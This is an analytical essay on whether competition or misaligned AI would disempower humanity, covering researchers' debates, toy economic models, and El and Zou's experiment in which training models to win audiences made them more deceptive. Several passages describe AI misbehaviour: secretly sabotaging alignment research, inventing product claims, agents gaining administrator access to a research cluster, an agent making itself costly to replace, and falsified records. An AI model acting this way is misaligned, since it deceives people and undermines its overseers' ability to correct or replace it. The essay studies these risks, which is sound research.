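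Großmann explains why the definition of "misaligned" matters. Some writers call a system misaligned when it departs from a target, such as its developer's intentions, while others also use the word for systems that harm society. Under the second usage, AI that disempowered humanity would count as misaligned, so the claim that disempowerment requires misalignment would be true by definition and could not show whether obedient systems are safe.

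But even when both sides define "aligned" the same way, they expect different results from aligned AI systems. After Kulveit explained what he meant by the term, Davidson answered that he still disagreed. If AI systems served their developers that well, Davidson said, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long, neither seeking power nor fully serving people. He imagines millions of AI systems researching alignment at more than 100 times human speed during the years that gradual disempowerment would take. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they made no progress because they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI. He allows that AI might stay moderately misaligned if people's wishes are very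 hard to specify or if companies choose not to make AI truthful.

### Two groups of owners

Krueger uses a simple model to explain why competition might defeat even people with well-aligned AI. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and only the team with more power at the end survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but that its people will no longer run it.

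Greenblatt asks why only one team can survive, and how much it really costs to stay in charge. An example with money helps to separate these questions. Suppose two groups of owners start with £1 million each. One group delegates every decision to AI, and its capital grows at 20% a year. The other has people review important decisions, which slows its growth to 15%. After t years, the careful group's share of the total is:

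share = 1.15^t / (1.15^t + 1.20^t)

| Years | Careful group | Delegating group | Careful group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 million | £1 million | 50% |
| 20 | £16 million | £38 million | 30% |
| 50 | £1,084 million | £9,100 million | 11% |

The careful owners are more than 1,000 times richer after 50 years, but they own a much smaller share of the economy. If land or political influence goes to the highest bidder, they will usually be outbid. But people still own all the capital. The example shows only that wealth shifts from one group of owners to another, which is the concentration of power that Davidson already accepts.

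For everyone to lose power, the delegated capital would also have to stop serving its owners. Suppose that each year the owners lose control of 2% of the delegated capital they still control, perhaps because AI-run companies keep reinvesting profits in growth that benefits no one in particular. The delegated capital still grows at 20% a year, but after 50 years only 36% of it serves its owners. Including the careful group's capital, about 43% of the total would be under people's control, and that share would keep falling.

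Each owner would still have a reason to delegate. The capital that the delegating group still controlled would grow at 17.6% a year, compared with 15% for the careful group, and after 50 years it would be worth about three times as much. Delegation would be less profitable than caution only if the annual loss were more than about 4.2%. A loss below that threshold is therefore more dangerous in one respect than a larger one, because competition rewards the owners who accept it.

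The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has yet shown that any such loss would occur. Davidson would probably call such a loss misalignment. Kulveit could reply that the AI systems had done exactly what their companies wanted. Either way, the thesis needs evidence that owners would lose control of their capital, and the fact that delegation is faster is not evidence of that.

Greenblatt also challenges the assumption that careful owners' wealth would grow more slowly than their rivals' every year. He argues that an aligned AI could pursue growth just as hard as a rival's AI and still let its owners decide how to use the wealth in the end. Safety might set them back only once, at the start. If the careful group began a year late and then grew at 20% a year like everyone else, its share would stay at about 45% forever. Krueger expects the disadvantage to continue, because checking thoroughly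 that a system deserves trust will be expensive, and people who skip the checks will get ahead.

Greenblatt is less optimistic if alignment is still unsolved. He imagines two companies in a race that only one can win, with the more careful company equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it stops for a month to work on alignment, it can win only if it was more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. If a month's work succeeds half the time, the company wins with aligned AI in only one case in six. If it didn't need to stop, it would win half the time. But he regards this as an alignment failure made worse by a race, and thinks "gradual disempowerment" doesn't describe it well.

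### Whether owning AI means controlling it

Kulveit doubts that legal ownership would keep giving people real control. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money. Officials now collect it in his name, but he has almost no say. Shareholders might likewise receive income from AI-run companies without understanding or influencing what those companies do.

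Kulveit sees a similar problem in government. If a state's AI systems are loyal to the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to a particular person, such as the president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the systems' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

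Greenblatt makes a similar argument about companies. A company exists to serve its shareholders, who gain nothing by being disempowered. They and the board can vote against changes that would weaken them, without needing cooperation from anyone outside the company. He accepts that aligning every AI with an organization's mission instead of with people would be dangerous, but he expects the people who run organizations to be too shrewd to do that. He is concerned with who gets to spend the profits, regardless of how many decisions AI makes.

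Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control leaders have even now. A chief executive or prime minister gets money, status and some power, but in return has to help the institution grow or survive. This comes close to the structural claim that position explains power. It describes many leaders well, but the shareholders, voters and rivals who constrain them are also people, so it doesn't show that an institution could go on ignoring all of them at once.

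There is no exact historical precedent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, but they missed out on most of the wealth that industry created. He also mentions absolute monarchs who became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's essay objects that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. The monarchy is therefore a better precedent for a violent takeover.

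The aristocracy is a better precedent for gradual loss, but it partly supports Davidson, because the aristocrats lost power to other human owners. They could also have invested more in factories, and future owners would have AI systems to advise them on where to invest. A reply on Kulveit's behalf is that good advice isn't always enough, since most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. But the same rules would also keep out most AI systems and give an advantage to the people who are allowed to invest, which again suggests concentration of power.

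People without capital would depend on the state. The same reply says that a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Davidson suggests taxing AI to give everybody some capital, which the law would require them to invest, and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government decision each year, but it would still depend on the government enforcing their property rights after it no longer needed their work.

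Duvenaud expects the most serious pressure to come late. For a long time, people might live in luxury while the machine economy kept doubling. Eventually land or energy would become scarce, and others might consider it wasteful for a family to have an acre to itself when the same resources could run millions of digital minds. Greenblatt replies that keeping people alive is cheap. He estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's income today. If the economy grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.1%. If food prices rose as fast as the economy, it would stay at 1%, and owners could still easily afford to feed everyone, though they might not choose to.

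Elsewhere, Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some have loyal human representatives, but the representatives gradually lose influence because they can't always create wealth as freely as independent humans. Taxes and competing bids for the forest rise until even monkeys with investments have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent. Davidson responds to a similar comparison by arguing that nobody set up the human economy to supply monkeys with goods, while the AI economy would start out supplying people. That is a good answer as long as people hold most of the money, but it becomes weaker if they lose control of capital, as in the 2% example.

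Kulveit's point about culture is stronger than the historical comparisons, because it challenges the idea that people's preferences could constrain AI. Since culture shapes those preferences, whoever produces most of it influences what people want to buy. He says that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, most of whom have very little money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But many would own them through companies that compete for attention, and shareholders who want dividends may never check how a company's AI affects what their own children want.

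Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income from the machine economy, yet he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. This estimate is less opposed to Davidson's view than it may appear, because it covers every cause and because the future Duvenaud considers most likely is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. By "doom" he means the destruction of almost everything he values, and he counts a world where more competitive beings replace humanity and flourish. He says his estimate would be only 5–10% if he considered such a world good.

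### Whether warnings would be enough

Truthful advice protects people only if they can get it, believe it and act on it. Davidson tested his own view by imagining how this protection might fail even if developers knew how to align AI. Companies might stop offering truthful answers on topics that made them look bad, and customers and governments might prefer systems that flattered them. Employees might come to believe their company's version. A minority would still use truthful AI, but if they owned less than 1% of the world's wealth, they could protect little more than their own share.

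Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that honesty might extend to things they can't. A company's staff would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for their own use. One fair objection is that political leaders already often choose bad advisers, but leaders who choose a flatterer can usually still hear from his critics. The danger would be greater if nearly every adviser ran on the same few models.

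Even people who believed a warning might be unable to act on it. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to keep people in charge of the economy and the army or hand control to AI. If both keep people in charge, each gains 3 a year. If only one hands over control, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both hand over control, each gains 2. A truthful adviser would tell each government that both countries would be better off if both kept people in charge, but also that handing over control is better for its own country whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1.

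Davidson expects such a contest to repeat, which would make an agreement easier to keep. A country that broke the agreement would gain an extra 1 this year but lose 1 in every later year, because the other country would hand over control as well. If each government cared about next year at least half as much as about this year, neither would gain by cheating. But this works only if a single year's lead isn't decisive and each country can see what the other is doing. Davidson says inspection might fail because an AI sent to verify a rival's AI would need to see its training data and code, and the rival might refuse if it didn't trust the inspector.

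Duvenaud says that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they may be disempowered even though they see it coming. He accepts that an AI loyal to one person would try to help her avoid this, and he isn't certain that it would fail. He thinks the main empirical question is whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed. They might also compete to make binding threats first, and a state with a weaker diplomat might reject a fair agreement because it suspected a trick.

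Agreement can also be difficult when everyone would benefit from it because, as Krueger notes, there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Suppose cooperation would be worth 10 to two companies together. Both would gain from either a 5–5 or an 8–2 split, but a company that thinks it deserves 8 may refuse 5. Truthful advisers could tell both companies what they were losing by delaying without settling who should give way.

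Krueger adds that some leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting an AI take over everything they own. Each leader who did this would gain an advantage in the meantime and put pressure on the others to follow. Davidson replies that such a leader could hand control to an AI that represented his interests. That would protect what he cared about, but if he cared only about the next hundred years, an AI that served him perfectly would have no reason to protect anyone after that.

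### When aligned parts don't make an aligned whole

These coordination failures illustrate Großmann's more general claim that alignment doesn't compose. He means that even if each AI system is aligned, a group of them may not be, and an aligned group may still have harmful effects once it interacts with people and institutions. Developers would therefore have to check alignment again at each level.

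Suppose a thousand firms each tell an AI agent to recruit technicians as cheaply as possible. Training a beginner costs £20,000, and a rival can hire her as soon as she qualifies, so each agent hires only experienced people. Ten years later, many of those technicians have retired and no one has trained replacements. The firms face a shortage that none of them wanted, even though every agent followed its instructions.

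Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, Shen and co-authors compared single agents with multi-agent organizations, using models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organizations achieved their business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and co-authors counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and co-authors found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially change what the group decided.

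As Großmann acknowledges, these studies use different definitions of alignment, and none of them shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The organizations that did worse on ethics may have exposed faults in the models that tests of single agents had missed. Even without the experiments, the earlier example of the two countries shows that faithful advisers can produce an outcome both governments regret. The experiments could help establish how often this happens and how serious it is, but so far they provide little evidence about either.

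Kulveit and colleagues also need a stronger claim than Großmann's. The firms that ran out of technicians got a bad result, but they kept control of their agents and could agree to share the cost of training. For everyone to be disempowered, many aligned systems would together have to take away people's ability to change course. Greenblatt thinks that if some organizations drifted away from what people wanted, others could stop them through the courts, and that any that escaped would probably hold only part of the world's resources. This is reassuring if the failures are confined to a few organizations, but much less so if the same incentives affect all of them, as in the labour market.

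## Whether structural and misalignment explanations can be combined

The argument about aligned AI treats competition and misalignment as rival explanations of how people might lose power, but each could also make the other worse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) offered an early way to relate the two.

### Accident, misuse and structure

At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Misalignment would count as a kind of accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention only to the last step before the harm, and they added a third, structure, for the incentives and surroundings that lead up to that step. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused.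 Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent but disputed interpretation helped to start and widen the war.

To tell the categories apart, they ask what would happen if one person or system behaved differently. The accident or misuse perspective fits if the risk would fall a lot, and the structural perspective fits if it would stay about the same. The answer depends on whose behaviour one imagines changing. The July attack on Hugging Face looks structural if one imagines removing the agent that started the main message board, but much less so if one imagines changing what OpenAI did.

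One event can therefore belong to more than one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that if "structural risk" means risk with especially important structural causes, the category has vague boundaries. "Structural" can also carry a moral meaning. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the word suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns causes rather than blame, so competition might explain why a company cut corners without excusing it.

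They also argue that influence runs in both directions: incentives affect how people build and use AI, and AI changes the incentives. This suggests several ways to join the two explanations:

- Competition produces misaligned agents.
- Competition gives authority to agents that are already misaligned.
- Misaligned agents change markets, institutions or rules in their own favour.
- Competition and misalignment could each disempower people alone.

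All four could be true of the same society.

### Training a model to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They used two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

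El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write messages like the winning ones. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. The trained models then wrote about 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked these for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

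The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made the model no more persuasive.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
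| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the rate of harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and every kind of harmful behaviour measured.

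The paper's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods, so pairing them makes the effect look tidier than it was. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low rate, amounting to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

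Winning and dishonesty did not always go together either. Qwen became slightly more deceptive in sales while gaining almost nothing, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from retraining in general rather than from competition.

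Competition seems to make a model dishonest mainly when its audience rewards dishonesty. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of short biographies. The models' win rates rose by about as much or more, but harmful behaviour increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, populism and misrepresentation still rose, disinformation in elections stayed the same, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

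Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated people, but it doesn't show that buyers reward false claims. A real customer could return the case after finding that it wasn't silicone, but the training included no such feedback.

El and Zou use "misalignment" broadly enough to include populist rhetoric, which a campaign might want. An invented product detail better fits the narrower sense of the term, because the instructions forbade it. Even then, a company that rewards only sales can foresee that its model will put sales first.

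The experiment also gives an example of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o-mini on election messages, though they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. They could still train Qwen and Llama to write election messages, because one company's change in behaviour doesn't restrict people who use downloadable models.

### Putting a faulty system in charge

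Competition can also make a faulty system do more harm without changing the system itself. Krueger predicts, for example, that firms will buy cheaper but less faithful AI. The nearest real case is probably the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road.

The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path, according to the official investigation cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the emergency braking system could still have prevented the crash, but engineers had turned it off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

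Better software or a working emergency brake might have saved Herzberg. The software made an error, so it was not misaligned in Carlsmith's sense. But competition would matter in the same way if a system had the wrong goals, because people under pressure would be more likely to remove the safeguards that limit the damage.

States face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. Chin and colleagues worry that governments will bring AI into decisions about war because of threats that its sellers may have exaggerated. In that case, believing they were in a race would be enough to make governments adopt it. Chin and colleagues know of no evidence so far that AI has pushed humanity's decisions towards war.

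Competition can also take authority away from a system. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while people took an average of eleven. But service got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff.

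Klarna had a reason to correct the problem because its customers noticed. The firm with the recruiting agent would have no such reason to resume writing to people in the town the agent had dropped, since it still filled its vacancies. Competition is therefore a poor safeguard against faults that harm people outside the transaction, or that appear only once a company depends on the system.

### Agents that change their surroundings

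Agents can also influence institutions. Chin and colleagues argue that recommender systems and language models increasingly determine which ideas reach people, and so affect what societies want. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and co-authors with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

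This is evidence that software can change the views of voters, who are supposed to have some control over how governments regulate it. It doesn't show that the feed had this change as a goal or benefited from it. The agents that obtained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster come closer to changing their surroundings to their own advantage, although nobody knows whether they would have used that access to avoid being stopped.

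An agent could also protect its position in quieter ways. For example, an agent that manages a firm's supplier records could keep them in a format that other software can't easily read, instead of a standard one. If this raised the cost of replacing it from £50,000 to £400,000, a better agent that saved the firm £100,000 a year would take four years to pay for itself instead of six months. The managers would still have the authority to replace the agent, but much less reason to use it.

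Chin and colleagues describe this sort of lock-in as one way an organization can lose the ability to change its goals. The agent might choose the awkward format because it works faster, not because it wants to keep its job. To test which explanation fits, the firm could tell some copies of the agent that it planned to replace them and tell others that it didn't. If the copies that expected replacement chose the awkward format much more often, that would support an explanation based on the agent's goals. If both groups chose it equally often, a structural explanation would probably be enough.

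The two explanations can also reinforce each other here. A firm with patient owners might accept a four-year wait for its money, but one losing business to a rival might not be able to. Competition would then protect the agent's position whether or not the agent had planned it.

### When either could be enough

Kulveit and colleagues think competition could disempower people even if AI systems were aligned, although Davidson considers this unlikely. By contrast, Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a single capable agent's incentives can leave people with authority in name only, even when its goal is benevolent.

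Neither process would happen in complete isolation. The developers' incentives in Carlsmith's argument often come from competition. Gradual disempowerment needs AI that can do most of people's work, and some of those systems will probably be imperfectly aligned. But one process can be enough to disempower people even when the other is also present. If strong competition would disempower people anyway, better alignment alone won't protect them. Reducing competition alone won't protect them either if a misaligned agent would still take control.

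### A common vocabulary

Chin and colleagues offer terms that can describe both explanations. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would be met without any action don't count, so nobody controls whether the sun rises. They also insist on specifying who has control and over what. For example, a delivery company may control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling each driver's route.

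On their account, control requires four things, and either competition or a misaligned agent could undermine each one. The examples here are illustrations, not findings.

| What control requires | How competition might undermine it | How a misaligned agent might undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | A government can't slow automation without losing business to other countries | An agent makes itself too expensive to replace |
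| Observing, deciding and acting | Managers have no time to check their agents' work | An agent falsifies its records |
| Enough capacity to cope with problems | A firm has dismissed the staff who could take over | Agents act faster than staff can respond |
| Subordinates whose goals fit well enough | Managers earn bonuses for growth that harms the public | An agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

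An AI agent can be both a tool that a firm uses to pursue its goals and an entity that sets goals of its own. The recruiting agent fits the first description in some parts of its work and the second in others. People can also lose control without AI gaining any. If thousands of people sent AI-generated evidence to a court, the judges might be unable to decide cases on time, but no AI system would be in charge of the court.

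The framework also helps explain why two accounts of one event can both be right. Chin and colleagues discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after its launch in 1986. One account is that a rubber seal failed in the cold. Another is that NASA's goal of frequent launches conflicted with its goal of safe ones. A congressional committee found that pressure to make 24 flights a year contributed directly to unsafe operations. An engineer redesigning the seal needs the first account, and an official setting the launch schedule needs the second.

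But the vocabulary doesn't cover competition, which is an important gap for this dispute. Chin and colleagues leave to future work situations in which several parties respond to one another's choices. Their terms can describe a government that can't slow down, but they don't explain why two governments would each speed up when both would prefer not to.

The definition also doesn't depend on whether a goal is good, so a dictator who reliably gets what he wants counts as in control. Translating two explanations into the same terms doesn't show how much each contributes. Finding that out requires comparing what would happen with and without each factor.

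### Why the "real cause" may have no single answer

The following probabilities of disempowerment are invented, but they show what such a comparison involves.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 2% | 10% |
| Misaligned AI | 30% | 60% |

In the worst case, the risk is 60%. Solving alignment alone would reduce it to 10%, a drop of 50 percentage points, and weakening competition alone would reduce it to 30%, a drop of 30 points. These drops add up to 80 points, but doing both would reduce the risk by only 58 points, to 2%.

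The other 22 points are counted twice. One way to see why is to imagine 100 possible futures with misaligned AI and strong competition, in 60 of which people lose power:

- In 2, they would lose it even with aligned AI and weak competition.
- In 8, strong competition would be enough, even with aligned AI.
- In 28, misaligned AI would be enough, even with weak competition.
- In 22, they lose it only because both are present.

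Solving alignment would save 50 futures (the 28 and the 22), and weakening competition would save 30 (the 8 and the 22). Either remedy alone would save the 22. Asking whether competition or misalignment was the real cause in those futures is like asking whether Herzberg died because of the software or the disabled brake. If a change to either would have saved her, there is no reason to single out one as the only cause.

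The credit also depends on the order of the remedies. If people solve alignment first, that saves 50 points, and weakening competition afterwards saves only 8. If they weaken competition first, that saves 30 points, and solving alignment afterwards saves 28. The average over the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, credits alignment with 39 points and competition with 19. It is a reasonable rule for dividing the credit, but it doesn't show which factor did more in the 22 futures.

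Even with all four probabilities, a table like this can't show how often the factors act together and how often each is sufficient. The probabilities would be the same if there were 8 futures in which either factor alone would be enough, none in which only competition would be enough, 20 in which only misalignment would be enough, and 30 that needed both. Finding out how the factors combine would require evidence about the process itself, such as whether competition changed the agents' goals or only gave them more authority.

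Some causal questions are still worth asking, such as how much a particular remedy would help given everything else people have done. For alignment, the answer is 50 points under strong competition and 28 under weak competition, and both answers are correct.

### Where the explanations still compete

Combining the explanations doesn't settle how large the numbers are. The most disputed is the 10% for aligned AI under strong competition. Someone who shares Davidson's view might put it at 3%, in which case solving alignment would remove 57 of the 58 points that both remedies could remove together. Someone closer to Kulveit might put it at 45%. Solving alignment would then remove only 15 points, while weakening competition would still remove 30. With the other figures unchanged, weakening competition becomes the better single remedy once this number exceeds 30%.

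The 10% can also depend on how misalignment is defined. If the definition includes AI systems that serve their company at the public's expense, some futures would move from the top row of the table to the bottom one, which might lower the figure.

Which remedy to try first is a separate disagreement, because the one that would reduce risk the most may not be the best one to start with. Alignment research might, for example, succeed half the time under strong competition and nine times in ten under weak competition, because developers would have more time. Research alone would then reduce the expected risk from 60% to 35%. An agreement to weaken competition, with a one-in-five chance of success, would reduce it only to 54% on its own.

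If people could choose only one, they should choose the research. But trying for the agreement first and then doing the research would reduce the expected risk to about 29%, so the attempt would be worthwhile even though it would probably fail. The advantage would disappear if the negotiations took so much money and attention from the research that it succeeded only about 35% of the time under strong competition.

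Zwetsloot and Dafoe give reasons to expect such agreements to be difficult. Countries would have to agree on the problem and on where to draw the lines, and they would need ways to monitor one another and punish violations. No higher authority can impose a solution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also point to successes, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Those precedents carry less weight if a country could hide AI development more easily than missile defences or factories that make banned chemicals.

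The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a loss. A misalignment explanation usually compares what an AI system does with what somebody wanted. A follower of Foucault doubts that people's wants can serve as an independent standard, because power shapes those wants too.

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 700 of whom object to letting an AI system set the local budget. After five years of reading AI-written news, only 300 still object. The number who have lost something has fallen to 300 if we go by what people want now, but it is still 700 if we go by what they wanted at the start. Using current preferences would let a system reduce the harm it does by changing people's minds, while using the original ones would treat every change of mind as a harm.

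Chin and colleagues would ask whether the new preference still serves people's higher-level goals, such as living in a fair town. This helps when someone would, on reflection, recognize a conflict between the two. But they acknowledge that the changed preference can feel authentic, and higher-level goals can change as well. The people who preferred the trained sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment are an easier case, because a claim about silicone can be checked against the product. It is much harder to check whether people ought to want a say in their town's budget.

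A different measure is whether the townspeople could take the decision back if they changed their minds again. They might vote to do so and find that the town no longer employed anyone who could prepare a budget. That would be a loss of control under Chin and colleagues' definition, whatever people had wanted in the meantime. Davidson and Kulveit could both use this measure, and it would fit either explanation of the loss. It would not satisfy a Foucauldian who worried that nobody in the town would ever want to hold the vote.
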